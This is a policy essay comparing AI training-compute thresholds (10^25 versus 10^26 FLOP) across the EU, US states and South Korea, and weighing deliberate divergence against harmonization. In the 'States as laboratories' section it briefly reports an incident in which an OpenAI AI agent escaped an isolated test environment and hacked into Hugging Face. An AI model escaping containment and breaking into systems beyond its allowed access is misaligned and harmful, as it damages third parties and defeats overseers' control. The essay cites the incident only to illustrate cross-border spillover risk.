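# Should countries set different training-compute thresholds for AI? The case for and against deliberate divergence

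## What is a training-compute threshold, and which ones are in force?

Several governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) models according to how much computation was used to train them. A developer that exceeds a set amount, called a training-compute threshold, takes on extra duties, because a model trained with that much computation may be able to cause large-scale harm. The European Union (EU) set its threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

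A model trained with at least 10^25 but less than 10^26 operations (the middle band) therefore brings its developer extra duties in the EU but none under the other four laws. Governments could eliminate this band by agreeing on one threshold (harmonization), or they could keep their thresholds different on purpose (deliberate divergence). The arguments for divergence are that governments can learn from each other's choices, that populations tolerate different risks, and that a single shared threshold could fail everywhere at once. The objections are that developers may seek out the most lenient jurisdiction (forum shopping) and that every additional rule costs money to follow. Few published works make these arguments about compute thresholds specifically, and most of the reasoning comes from older debates about federalism, finance and trade.

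### How to count training compute

An AI model is a large set of numbers called parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them as the model processes text or other data in short pieces called tokens. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

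A FLOP count is a total number of operations, which is easy to confuse with a speed because chip makers advertise operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, roughly 10,000 of these chips would need a year to reach 10^26. Real training runs take longer because chips spend much of their time below full speed.

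That is one way to arrive at a total: multiply the chips by their speed and their running time. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, set beside it a second method that starts from the size of the model. The standard approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. Passing one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. (In models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, N counts the active ones.)

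Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which is close to the published dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from 2024:

C = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU threshold and a little over a third of California's, so the model falls in the middle band. With the same number of parameters, the developer would cross the EU threshold at about 4.2 trillion tokens and California's at about 42 trillion.

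The formula covers only the main training run, or pre-training. Developers then improve the model with further training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and a scoring process rewards the good ones. Laws differ on what they add to the total for work beyond the main run. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the California statute, adds fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also includes the generation of synthetic data (training material produced by another AI model), which California's list does not mention. A developer could therefore arrive at two different totals for one model, with the total just below 10^26 under California's law but above it under the EU's.

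Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute. One reason was practical, as downstream firms fine-tune the same model many times. The other was that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the largest share they knew of for a general-purpose model was 14%. A year later, developers had begun to put much more effort into the stages after pre-training, which weakened the second reason. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, then recommended counting by default all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters, with specific exclusions.

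### Why regulators use it

To act before a dangerous model reaches the public, regulators need a test they can apply early. Training compute is unusual because a developer can estimate it from its plans before training starts and calculate it cheaply before release. A company that rents out the chips can help verify the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Heim and Koessler argue that the test is also hard to evade, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. And because using more compute costs more, the threshold mostly exempts small firms.

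Training compute is less closely linked to danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between training compute and how well a model predicts its data. Models that predict better tend to have broader abilities, some of which, such as hacking, can do harm. But these are only tendencies, and some models trained with a great deal of compute pose little risk, while some small ones may be very risky. Algorithms also improve, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

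The EU and California thresholds are a factor of ten apart. Heim and Koessler report estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute. A well-tuned model between the two thresholds could therefore match a plainer one above 10^26, and neither threshold separates safe models from dangerous ones nearly as precisely as the exponents suggest. The gap also represents only around 20 months of growth in training compute, at the rate of about fourfold a year that Heim and Koessler give.

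For these reasons, Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds only as a first filter. Crossing one should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safeguards a developer needs. Erben and colleagues agree but are more cautious about relying on training compute. They note that its correlation with capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by computing for longer when they answer a question, which pre-training compute doesn't include. They think a threshold is best used to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time.

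### The thresholds in late 2026

The table gives the position in late October 2026, with the revoked American federal order for comparison.

| Law | Line (FLOP) | Effect of the number | Revenue test | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption | None | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect the model against theft and attack | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
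| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 | Indicator in Commission guidelines | None | Keep technical documentation; inform firms that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; summarise the training data | Duties apply since 2 August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Fixed definition | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | Publish transparency reports and a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
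| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Fixed definition | Same as California | Similar to California, but incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Fixed definition | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
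| South Korea, AI Basic Act and enforcement decree | At least 10^26 | One condition among several | None among the published criteria | Identify, assess and reduce risks; manage incidents; report to the ministry | Act in force since 22 January 2026; detailed notice still a draft in August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Fixed interim line | None | Notify the government of training; report on the security of the model; share the results of adversarial tests | Revoked 20 January 2025 |

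Under Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The threshold therefore shifts the burden of argument to the developer but does not settle whether a model poses systemic risk. The 10^23 FLOP figure has less legal force. The Commission and developers use it, alongside what the model can produce, to help judge whether a model is general-purpose.

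The three American states define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained, adaptable model) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their statutes set out no procedure for showing that such a model is harmless, and they don't let officials add a smaller model that looks dangerous. California instead requires its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. The EU can move faster, since the Commission may update its threshold without a new act of parliament.

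South Korea follows a third pattern, which combines a compute threshold with other criteria. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, the ministry calls systems at or above 10^26 "high-performance AI". To be regulated, a system must also meet criteria that the ministry publishes separately, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The US International Trade Administration lists these as the use of state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

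The Korean rules are also unfinished. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026 (Eichen, *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*), but seven months later developers still lacked the final notice on how to carry out the safety duties. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft of that notice, which includes rules on risk assessment, incident management and reporting deadlines. On 24 August 2026 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the ministry to delay the notice until a wider revision of the Act was complete (BSA, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안*, 2026).

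Secondary accounts disagree about New York's threshold. The legislature's first version of the RAISE Act required both training compute above 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some later summaries still include the cost test, among them *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), but the definitions in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, use only the compute figure and the $500 million revenue test.

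Several major jurisdictions appear to have no training-compute threshold in force. The United States has had none in general federal AI law since President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The United Kingdom has no general AI statute, and Japan's 2025 AI law promotes research and use without setting a compute threshold. China regulates AI services mainly by what they do and whom they reach, though an early draft of a Chinese AI law, which Heim and Koessler cite, listed training compute among the criteria for "critical AI".

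### Equal numbers, unequal duties

A compute threshold determines which models a law covers, but how much the law requires of their developers is a separate choice. The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the others in the table, which does not by itself make its law stricter. The three American states show the distinction well because they copied almost the same definitions.

All three states use training compute to decide which developers have duties, and revenue to decide how heavy those duties are. Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one has yearly revenue of $2 billion while the other has $300 million. All three states treat both as frontier developers. The smaller company must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, including facts such as the languages it supports and its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents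 and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the statutes define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The larger company has all of these duties and must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its own models internally.

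The three states' other requirements differ. A large developer that discovers a critical incident has 15 days to tell California, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours from the moment it has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. New York wants a disclosure statement every two years and Illinois every year, and both charge large developers for the cost of running the law. The biggest difference is that the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the company and must receive the unredacted documents, and the company must publish the report with limited redactions. California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use third parties. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 study by the think tank AEI, groups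 the three laws together as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That fairly describes what they have in common, but a developer at 2 × 10^26 faces noticeably stricter rules in Illinois than in California.

The smaller company above would also face different duties in the EU and California. The EU Act, which has no revenue test, would require it to evaluate its model and reduce systemic risks, while California would mostly require it to publish and report. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would change the rules for models between 10^25 and 10^26, but the two sets of duties would still differ for models above 10^26.

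### How many models lie above each line

The importance of the middle band depends on how many models are in it. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute used to train published models, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and 2 above 10^26. So about 28 models, more than nine in ten of those above the lower threshold, were in the middle band.

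*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how these numbers will grow. It starts with the world's total supply of AI compute, projected to grow about 4.1-fold a year, and allocates 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. It then divides that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when most of the compute went into the few largest models. The calculation was run 1,000 times with varied assumptions to produce a range for each year. The first two columns of figures below show the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, for all models released by the end of each year. The last column is the difference between the two medians, so it is only a rough guide to the middle band.

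| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Middle band (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 (0–0) | 23 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 38 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 53 |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 70 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 84 |

The number of models in the middle band, between 10^25 and 10^26, keeps growing, but their share of all models above 10^25 falls from more than four in five at the end of 2025 to about half at the end of 2028. The share falls sooner among new models. On these medians, about 15 models a year enter the band from 2026 to 2028, while the number entering above 10^26 each year rises from 17 to 34. The gap between the EU and California therefore affects a smaller share of each new generation of large models, and the models it affects fall further behind the most advanced ones.

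A threshold that moved with the technology would capture a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning also counted the models within a factor of ten of the largest one to date, and found a steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues think a threshold should capture. The counts under both fixed thresholds are moving away from that range, and the EU's count is already further from it because its threshold is lower.

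When Kumar and Manning applied their forecasting method to 2020 to 2023, the 90% intervals contained every observed count. This is encouraging, but the test used some of the same years that supplied the patterns. Their main assumptions also remain shaky. Published estimates of the share of AI compute that went into training in 2024 range from about 40% to 90%, and the database they used includes only notable models, which lowers the medians. The counts also don't measure how many models are regulated, because some of these models are available only in China, others came out before the EU duties began, and image or video generators may not count as general-purpose.

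It is hard to check whether the forecast for 2026 has come true, because most developers no longer publish their training compute totals. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was the only maker of the new reasoning models to have given details of its training methods or compute use. Outsiders can still estimate pre-training compute when a company reveals its hardware or model size. They have much less information about reinforcement learning and synthetic data, the parts of training that have grown most and that the laws treat differently. Officials may not know any more than outsiders do. In January 2026 the South Korean government believed that no existing model met its threshold, according to Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*, although Epoch had put two models above 10^26 nine months earlier. The extra Korean criteria might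 explain the difference, or the government might have used other estimates. The new laws in California, New York and Illinois will not resolve this for the public, because the transparency reports they require do not have to include the amount of compute.

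## Did governments mean to set different thresholds?

Governments mostly did not intend to set different thresholds. The United States and the EU settled on their numbers within six weeks of each other in late 2023, and no public document appears to compare the two. California then reused the US number. South Korea could have followed either, and its reasons for its choice are unclear.

### Two numbers in six weeks

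President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers should report to the government and to keep that definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order gives no reason for this interim figure. Kumar and Manning's median count of released models above 10^26 was still zero at the end of 2024, so the order would have given officials notice of the next generation of models without affecting existing ones.

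EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act on 9 December 2023. Recital 111 explains why training compute reasonably approximates what a model can do, and calls for an "initial threshold" that officials should adjust over time, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be 10^25. The Commission came closest to giving a reason in its published questions and answers about the Act, where it wrote that 10^25 captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, and that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. A threshold of 10^26 would have captured neither model.

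The EU therefore had a reason for its number, but there is no sign that it had a reason for differing from the United States. Its negotiators could have read the American order, but the Parliament, the Council and the Commission negotiate final texts in private, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone proposed matching it. The gap seems to be a by-product of different aims, since the EU wanted to cover existing models and the United States wanted notice of future ones.

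Even the EU's reason left much undecided. In a 2025 study for the Commission's research service, Erben and colleagues listed the question of which models the threshold should capture among the points that might still need clarifying. They added that science alone could not settle it, because the answer depends on the regulation's purpose.

### How 10^26 spread

California's threshold came from an earlier bill. In 2024 Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, a stricter law on large models, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. A forum post, *thoughts on sb 1047*, describes a version of that bill with a threshold of 10^26. That version would also have covered a model trained with less compute if its developer expected it to perform as well as a 10^26 model from 2024. As algorithms improved, the bill would have covered models trained with less and less compute.

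Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025 with the same compute threshold but without the rule for smaller models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a September hearing, shows that lawmakers argued about whom to cover. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the compute threshold. The committee lists no change to the threshold, and its summary of the bill doesn't explain why it was set at 10^26.

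California seems to have copied its threshold from Biden's order. Both count "integer or floating-point operations", an unusual phrase, whereas the EU counts only floating-point operations. California's legislators could also have used the EU's figure, because the duties attached to it had applied since August 2025. The federal figure was a placeholder that Biden's order was supposed to replace with something better considered, but President Trump had revoked the order before California adopted the figure.

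The number then spread to New York and Illinois. New York amended its law to follow California's, which is the clearest decision anywhere about how one threshold should relate to another. In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used 10^26 in their bill for compulsory government testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that a House draft from June 2026 largely followed the state laws' definition of a frontier model.

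South Korea's intent is less clear. Its AI Basic Act left the threshold to a government decree, which officials drafted in 2025, when both 10^25 and 10^26 were well known. They chose the higher figure and added further conditions. In January 2026 the government believed that no existing model met its threshold, which suggests that, like the Biden administration, it wanted to cover future models. The ministry doesn't appear to have published a reason for preferring 10^26, so it could have deliberately departed from the EU or simply copied the American figure.

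### Who can change each threshold

The EU has the most flexible procedure. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It does this through a delegated act, a rule the Commission adopts under powers granted by an existing law. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold but had not done so by late October 2026. The Act sets no date for reviewing the threshold, and Erben and colleagues proposed adding regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

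An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California something similar by letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but lawmakers removed that power, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Instead, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations, which only the legislature can act on. The statute requires the department to consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and to align with a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes. It has no equivalent instruction to align with EU law, so the review leans towards matching federal law.

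In South Korea the government can change the number by amending its decree, without a vote in parliament.

Because these procedures run separately, a gap between thresholds can close or open without anyone intending it. For example, the Commission might conclude in 2027 that 10^25 covers far more models than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues recommend, and raise its threshold to 10^26. The EU and California would then have the same threshold, even though the Commission only wanted to cover fewer models. If California's legislature raised its threshold to 10^27 a year later for similar reasons, the tenfold gap would return.

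### The American argument over 10^25

Congress may soon have to choose between the two numbers. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July 2026 and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

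The bill then divides developers above the threshold by revenue and spending. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports. A "large" developer, defined as one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years, would also need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would need continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

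The FRONTIER Act requires an Under Secretary of Commerce to review these thresholds at least every two years and publish the conclusion with its basis but, unusually, allows the Under Secretary only to raise them. This limit fits badly with the bill's instruction to set thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same dangerous ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and only Congress could do that. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is stricter still, because both houses would have to approve any new definition the Secretary of Energy proposed by joint resolution.

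Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, proposed the competing threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research and development budget of more than $1 billion. Nine months earlier, the company had supported SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

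In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, called the bill "a translation of those ideas into legislative language" but said it left some things out, according to a statement reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

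The evidence that the draft kept the framework's 10^25 threshold is weaker. It comes from David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI and who objects to the burden on startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports him as saying that the draft treats models above 10^25 as frontier systems. This matches the framework, so it is probably right. But it doesn't show whether the draft also kept the framework's revenue and spending test, which would exempt most startups.

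The bill's text may change. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. On 5 November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

### Would 10^25 mean agreeing with the EU?

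A federal threshold of 10^25 would match the EU's, but the financial test would make its coverage quite different. The table applies each rule to four invented developers that sell in both the EU and California and have had steady revenue and spending for three years.

| Developer | Largest model (FLOP) | AI revenue per year | AI research and development per year | EU | California | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic framework |
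|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | $300 million | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| B | 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | $3 billion | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| C | 1.5 × 10^26 | $50 million | $300 million | Covered | Covered, lighter duties | Covered, lowest tier | Not covered |
| D | 1.5 × 10^26 | $2 billion | $3 billion | Covered | Covered, heavier duties | Covered, middle tier | Covered |

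The framework matches the EU for the two rich developers but not for the two small ones. Developer C's model is above every threshold in the table. Surprisingly, only Anthropic's rule would exclude it, even though that rule has the lower threshold.

The reasons for the numbers also differ. Anthropic bases its scope on "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", whereas the Commission justified its figure as a way to capture the most advanced models of 2023. Anthropic must have known the EU's figure, since it sells models there, but its section on scope doesn't mention the EU.

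Those two aims would move a threshold in opposite directions over time. A threshold meant to catch dangerous models should fall as algorithms improve, and the framework predicts that the compute needed to train such models may fall. If the aim is to catch the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. An American threshold of 10^25 based on danger and a European threshold of 10^25 based on relative capability would be the same at first, but could diverge as soon as either side revised its number.

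Whether a threshold was revised would also depend on who had the power to revise it. Under the framework, an agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls the leaked draft "remarkably rigid" because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the draft also dropped the yearly review of scope, only Congress could change an American threshold of 10^25, while the Commission could still change the EU's.

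So if Congress adopted Anthropic's number for Anthropic's reasons, it would arrive at the EU's figure independently. This would become convergence if Congress also recorded that it wanted to match the EU and set up a way to keep the two thresholds the same.

### What would make a difference deliberate

A different threshold doesn't by itself show that a government meant to diverge. The government should also have recorded its reason for the number, so that others can check whether the reason still holds. It should have considered the other threshold, since it can't deliberately differ from one it didn't know about. And it should have set a review date, because a good reason for the gap may not last. The gap between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP affected nearly every large model in 2025 but will affect a much smaller share by 2028.

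None of the existing thresholds meets all of these conditions. The EU has a partial reason for its threshold, but there is no public record that it weighed the American figure, and it has set no fixed date for review. Biden's order came before the EU's agreement, so it could not have been a response to it. California has the best review schedule, with yearly recommendations, but it has never explained why it chose 10^26. South Korean officials almost certainly knew both the EU and American figures, but they appear to have published neither a reason for their choice nor a date for revisiting it.

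The two American proposals would do better in some respects. The FRONTIER Act would require a published reason every two years for raising the threshold or leaving it unchanged, but not for lowering it. Anthropic's framework has a stated basis and includes a yearly review, but it makes no comparison with the EU.

A gap may be useful or a mistake whether or not it was planned. But a government that wants to defend its gap now has to supply a reason that its lawmakers didn't give at the time. California could easily do this in the report that its Department of Technology already has to make every year on whether 10^26 is still right. The report could explain why the state should keep a threshold ten times higher than the EU's.

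## Can different thresholds teach governments anything?

California could defend its threshold by arguing that nobody yet knows the right number, and that governments will find it sooner if they try two numbers instead of one. So far, though, governments have learned a little from the differences between AI laws about duties, such as what developers should report, and almost nothing about whether 10^25 or 10^26 is the better threshold.

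### States as laboratories

The argument usually starts from *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, a 1932 case in which the US Supreme Court struck down Oklahoma's requirement that anyone making ice for sale hold a state licence. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, writing that a state may "serve as a laboratory" and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". He wanted courts to let states experiment, and didn't need to settle whether other states would learn from the results.

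The no-risk condition is hard to meet with AI because a model can harm people far outside the jurisdiction that regulates it (a spillover), whereas a bad ice law mostly hurts people who buy ice in Oklahoma. In July 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI escaped from an isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). People who live outside a jurisdiction with a high threshold have no say in that threshold, just as Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test.

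Two recent essays apply the laboratory argument to AI, though neither discusses compute thresholds. Howell (2024), in *Competition in AI Regulation*, compares rules to products. Nobody knows at first which rules suit a new industry, and competition between sets of rules reveals which ones work. She thinks rapid convergence on one global set would be the worst outcome, because a mistake would then hold the industry back everywhere.

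Howell's evidence comes from broadband, where the EU had stricter rules than the United States and saw less and later investment in new fixed lines. But the two markets differed in other ways, including how many homes already had cable, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap the rules caused. Howell also prefers, for now, voluntary standards that companies choose among. The results of such standards would be harder to interpret than those of two thresholds enforced by governments, because careful companies might choose the stricter standards.

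The economist Raghuram Rajan describes another kind of learning in Chicago Booth's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation*. In his scenario, American developers experiment and grow under light rules. When they expand into Europe, they face stricter standards, find cheap ways to comply, and may eventually bring those methods home. Rajan calls this the ideal scenario but admits that American companies could cause global harm before European regulators catch up.

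In this account, developers do most of the learning, and they do it because Europe's threshold is strict. If California also set its threshold at 10^25, developers of middle-band models would have at least as much reason to find cheap safety methods. A higher American threshold adds something only if the early freedom lets developers build useful things they otherwise wouldn't have.

### Why governments experiment too little, or too differently

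After Brandeis wrote about whether states may experiment with policy, economists asked whether they would want to. Susan Rose-Ackerman argued in *Risk Taking and Reelection* (1980) that they often wouldn't, because a government that tries a new policy bears the losses if it fails, while other governments can copy it without taking that risk if it works.

Suppose a trial costs one state $10 million and has an even chance of working, and a policy that works is worth $15 million to each of five states. The total expected benefit is $37.5 million, so the trial is worth running. But the state that pays for it can expect only $7.5 million in benefits, so each state waits for another to go first. Rose-Ackerman added that politicians care about reelection, so one who already expects to win has little reason to risk a new policy.

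*Experimentation in Federal Systems* (2015), by Steven Callander and Bård Harstad, identifies a further problem. In its model, districts with different preferences choose whether to pay for a trial and which policy to try. One district's success is more useful to another if the policy is close to what the other wants, so ideally they would try similar policies and share the results. Instead, each district picks a policy that its neighbour won't want to copy, so that the neighbour has to run its own trial. The experiments end up too dissimilar for the districts to learn much from each other.

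In Callander and Harstad's remedy, the central government lets districts experiment first and then imposes a common policy. This gives each district a reason to try a policy the others could accept, because doing so makes its policy more likely to become the common one.

Neither theory was written about compute thresholds, but both describe problems that exist here. The EU pays to supervise middle-band models, and California can wait for the findings. New York and Illinois copied California's threshold, so the three states can't learn anything about it from each other.

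The EU and California chose different thresholds, but they also chose different duties, revenue tests and counting rules, which makes one side's results hard for the other to use. There is no sign that either wanted to prevent copying. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the threshold in President Biden's order became a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. If so, they knew the American number when they chose a lower one, though the study doesn't explain why they did.

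### What states learned from driverless cars

American states have already tried different rules for one kind of AI, the driverless car. *The Future of AI Is in the States* (Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) catalogued state laws on these cars from 2010 to 2023. Eighteen states had authorised testing on public roads, but only five had laws on the privacy of data the vehicles collect. Florida let the operator of an autonomous vehicle use a phone, while California restricted phone use.

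The phone rules seem well suited to an experiment, because Florida's rule applies to any car in Florida and police can record each crash in the state where it happens. But Mallinson and colleagues describe how the rules differ without measuring how those differences affected safety. They warn that states won't necessarily learn from each other. States also adopt policies to compete for business, so a rule can spread without evidence that it works.

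California did learn something about driverless cars, but officials could see the problem from incidents, without comparing the state with Florida. In July 2026 the federal road safety agency told developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders, for example by blocking ambulances. In September Governor Newsom signed a law on remote drivers, emergency response and incident reporting, most of which takes effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026).

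### What a fair comparison would need

Governments can learn from two thresholds only if the groups of models being compared differ in just one respect, someone measures an outcome, and governments are willing to act on the result.

Comparable groups of models are hard to find. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 affects only models between those thresholds, so the useful comparison is between those subject to the EU's duties and those that aren't. But the same developers sell in most markets, so the same model falls into both groups. The only models left for the control group are those never offered in the EU, such as those sold only in China, and they differ in their users and in the other laws they face. Models above 10^26 would also be a poor control group because they tend to be more capable, and so may cause more trouble under any law.

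The laws also differ in their duties, not just their thresholds. A developer whose largest model is at 5 × 10^25 FLOP has all of the EU's systemic-risk duties and none under SB 53. If the EU's approach worked better, officials still couldn't tell which duty had helped, or whether a short transparency report at 10^25 would have done as well. The Commission could run a cleaner test by itself if it raised its threshold to 10^26 and left the duties alone. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 would lose those duties, and little else in the law would change. Officials could then compare the years before and after, although they would have to account for how much the technology changes from year to year.

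Safety work done for one regulator also changes the model everywhere. Imagine that the EU's duties halve the yearly rate of serious incidents from 2% to 1%, because evaluators find a flaw and the developer fixes it. The developer will probably release the corrected model in California too. Both places would then have a rate of 1%, and comparing them would wrongly suggest that the EU's duties did nothing. If safety methods flow back to the United States, as Rajan hopes, Americans will benefit, but governments won't be able to measure the effect of the EU's duties by comparing the two places.

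Governments also have to act on what they find. CSIS calls American states laboratories because they tried several kinds of AI bill, and only the modest ones became law. This tested what legislatures will pass, but nobody knows whether SB 1047's rules would have made models safer, because Newsom vetoed it. Lost political support can also return. CSIS's analysis, which ends in June 2026, found that compulsory shutdown powers had lost support, but by November an expert group convened by Newsom was recommending them.

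### Why rare incidents can't settle the question

The obvious outcome to measure is how often models cause serious harm. Serious harm is rare, though, and rare events take a lot of observation. The usual formula for comparing two rates is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where n is the number of model-years needed in each group (one model in use for one year is one model-year), and p₁ and p₂ are the yearly incident rates. The figure 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a study would report a difference where none exists one time in twenty. The figure 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. With assumed rates of 2% and 1%:

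n = 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300

The next table repeats the calculation for other rates. All the rates are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Yearly rate without the duties | Yearly rate with the duties | Model-years needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |
| 1.2% | 1% | About 43,000 |

In the last row, the duties still halve the EU's rate from 2% to 1%, but developers pass on 80% of that improvement to users outside the EU, whose rate falls to 1.2%.

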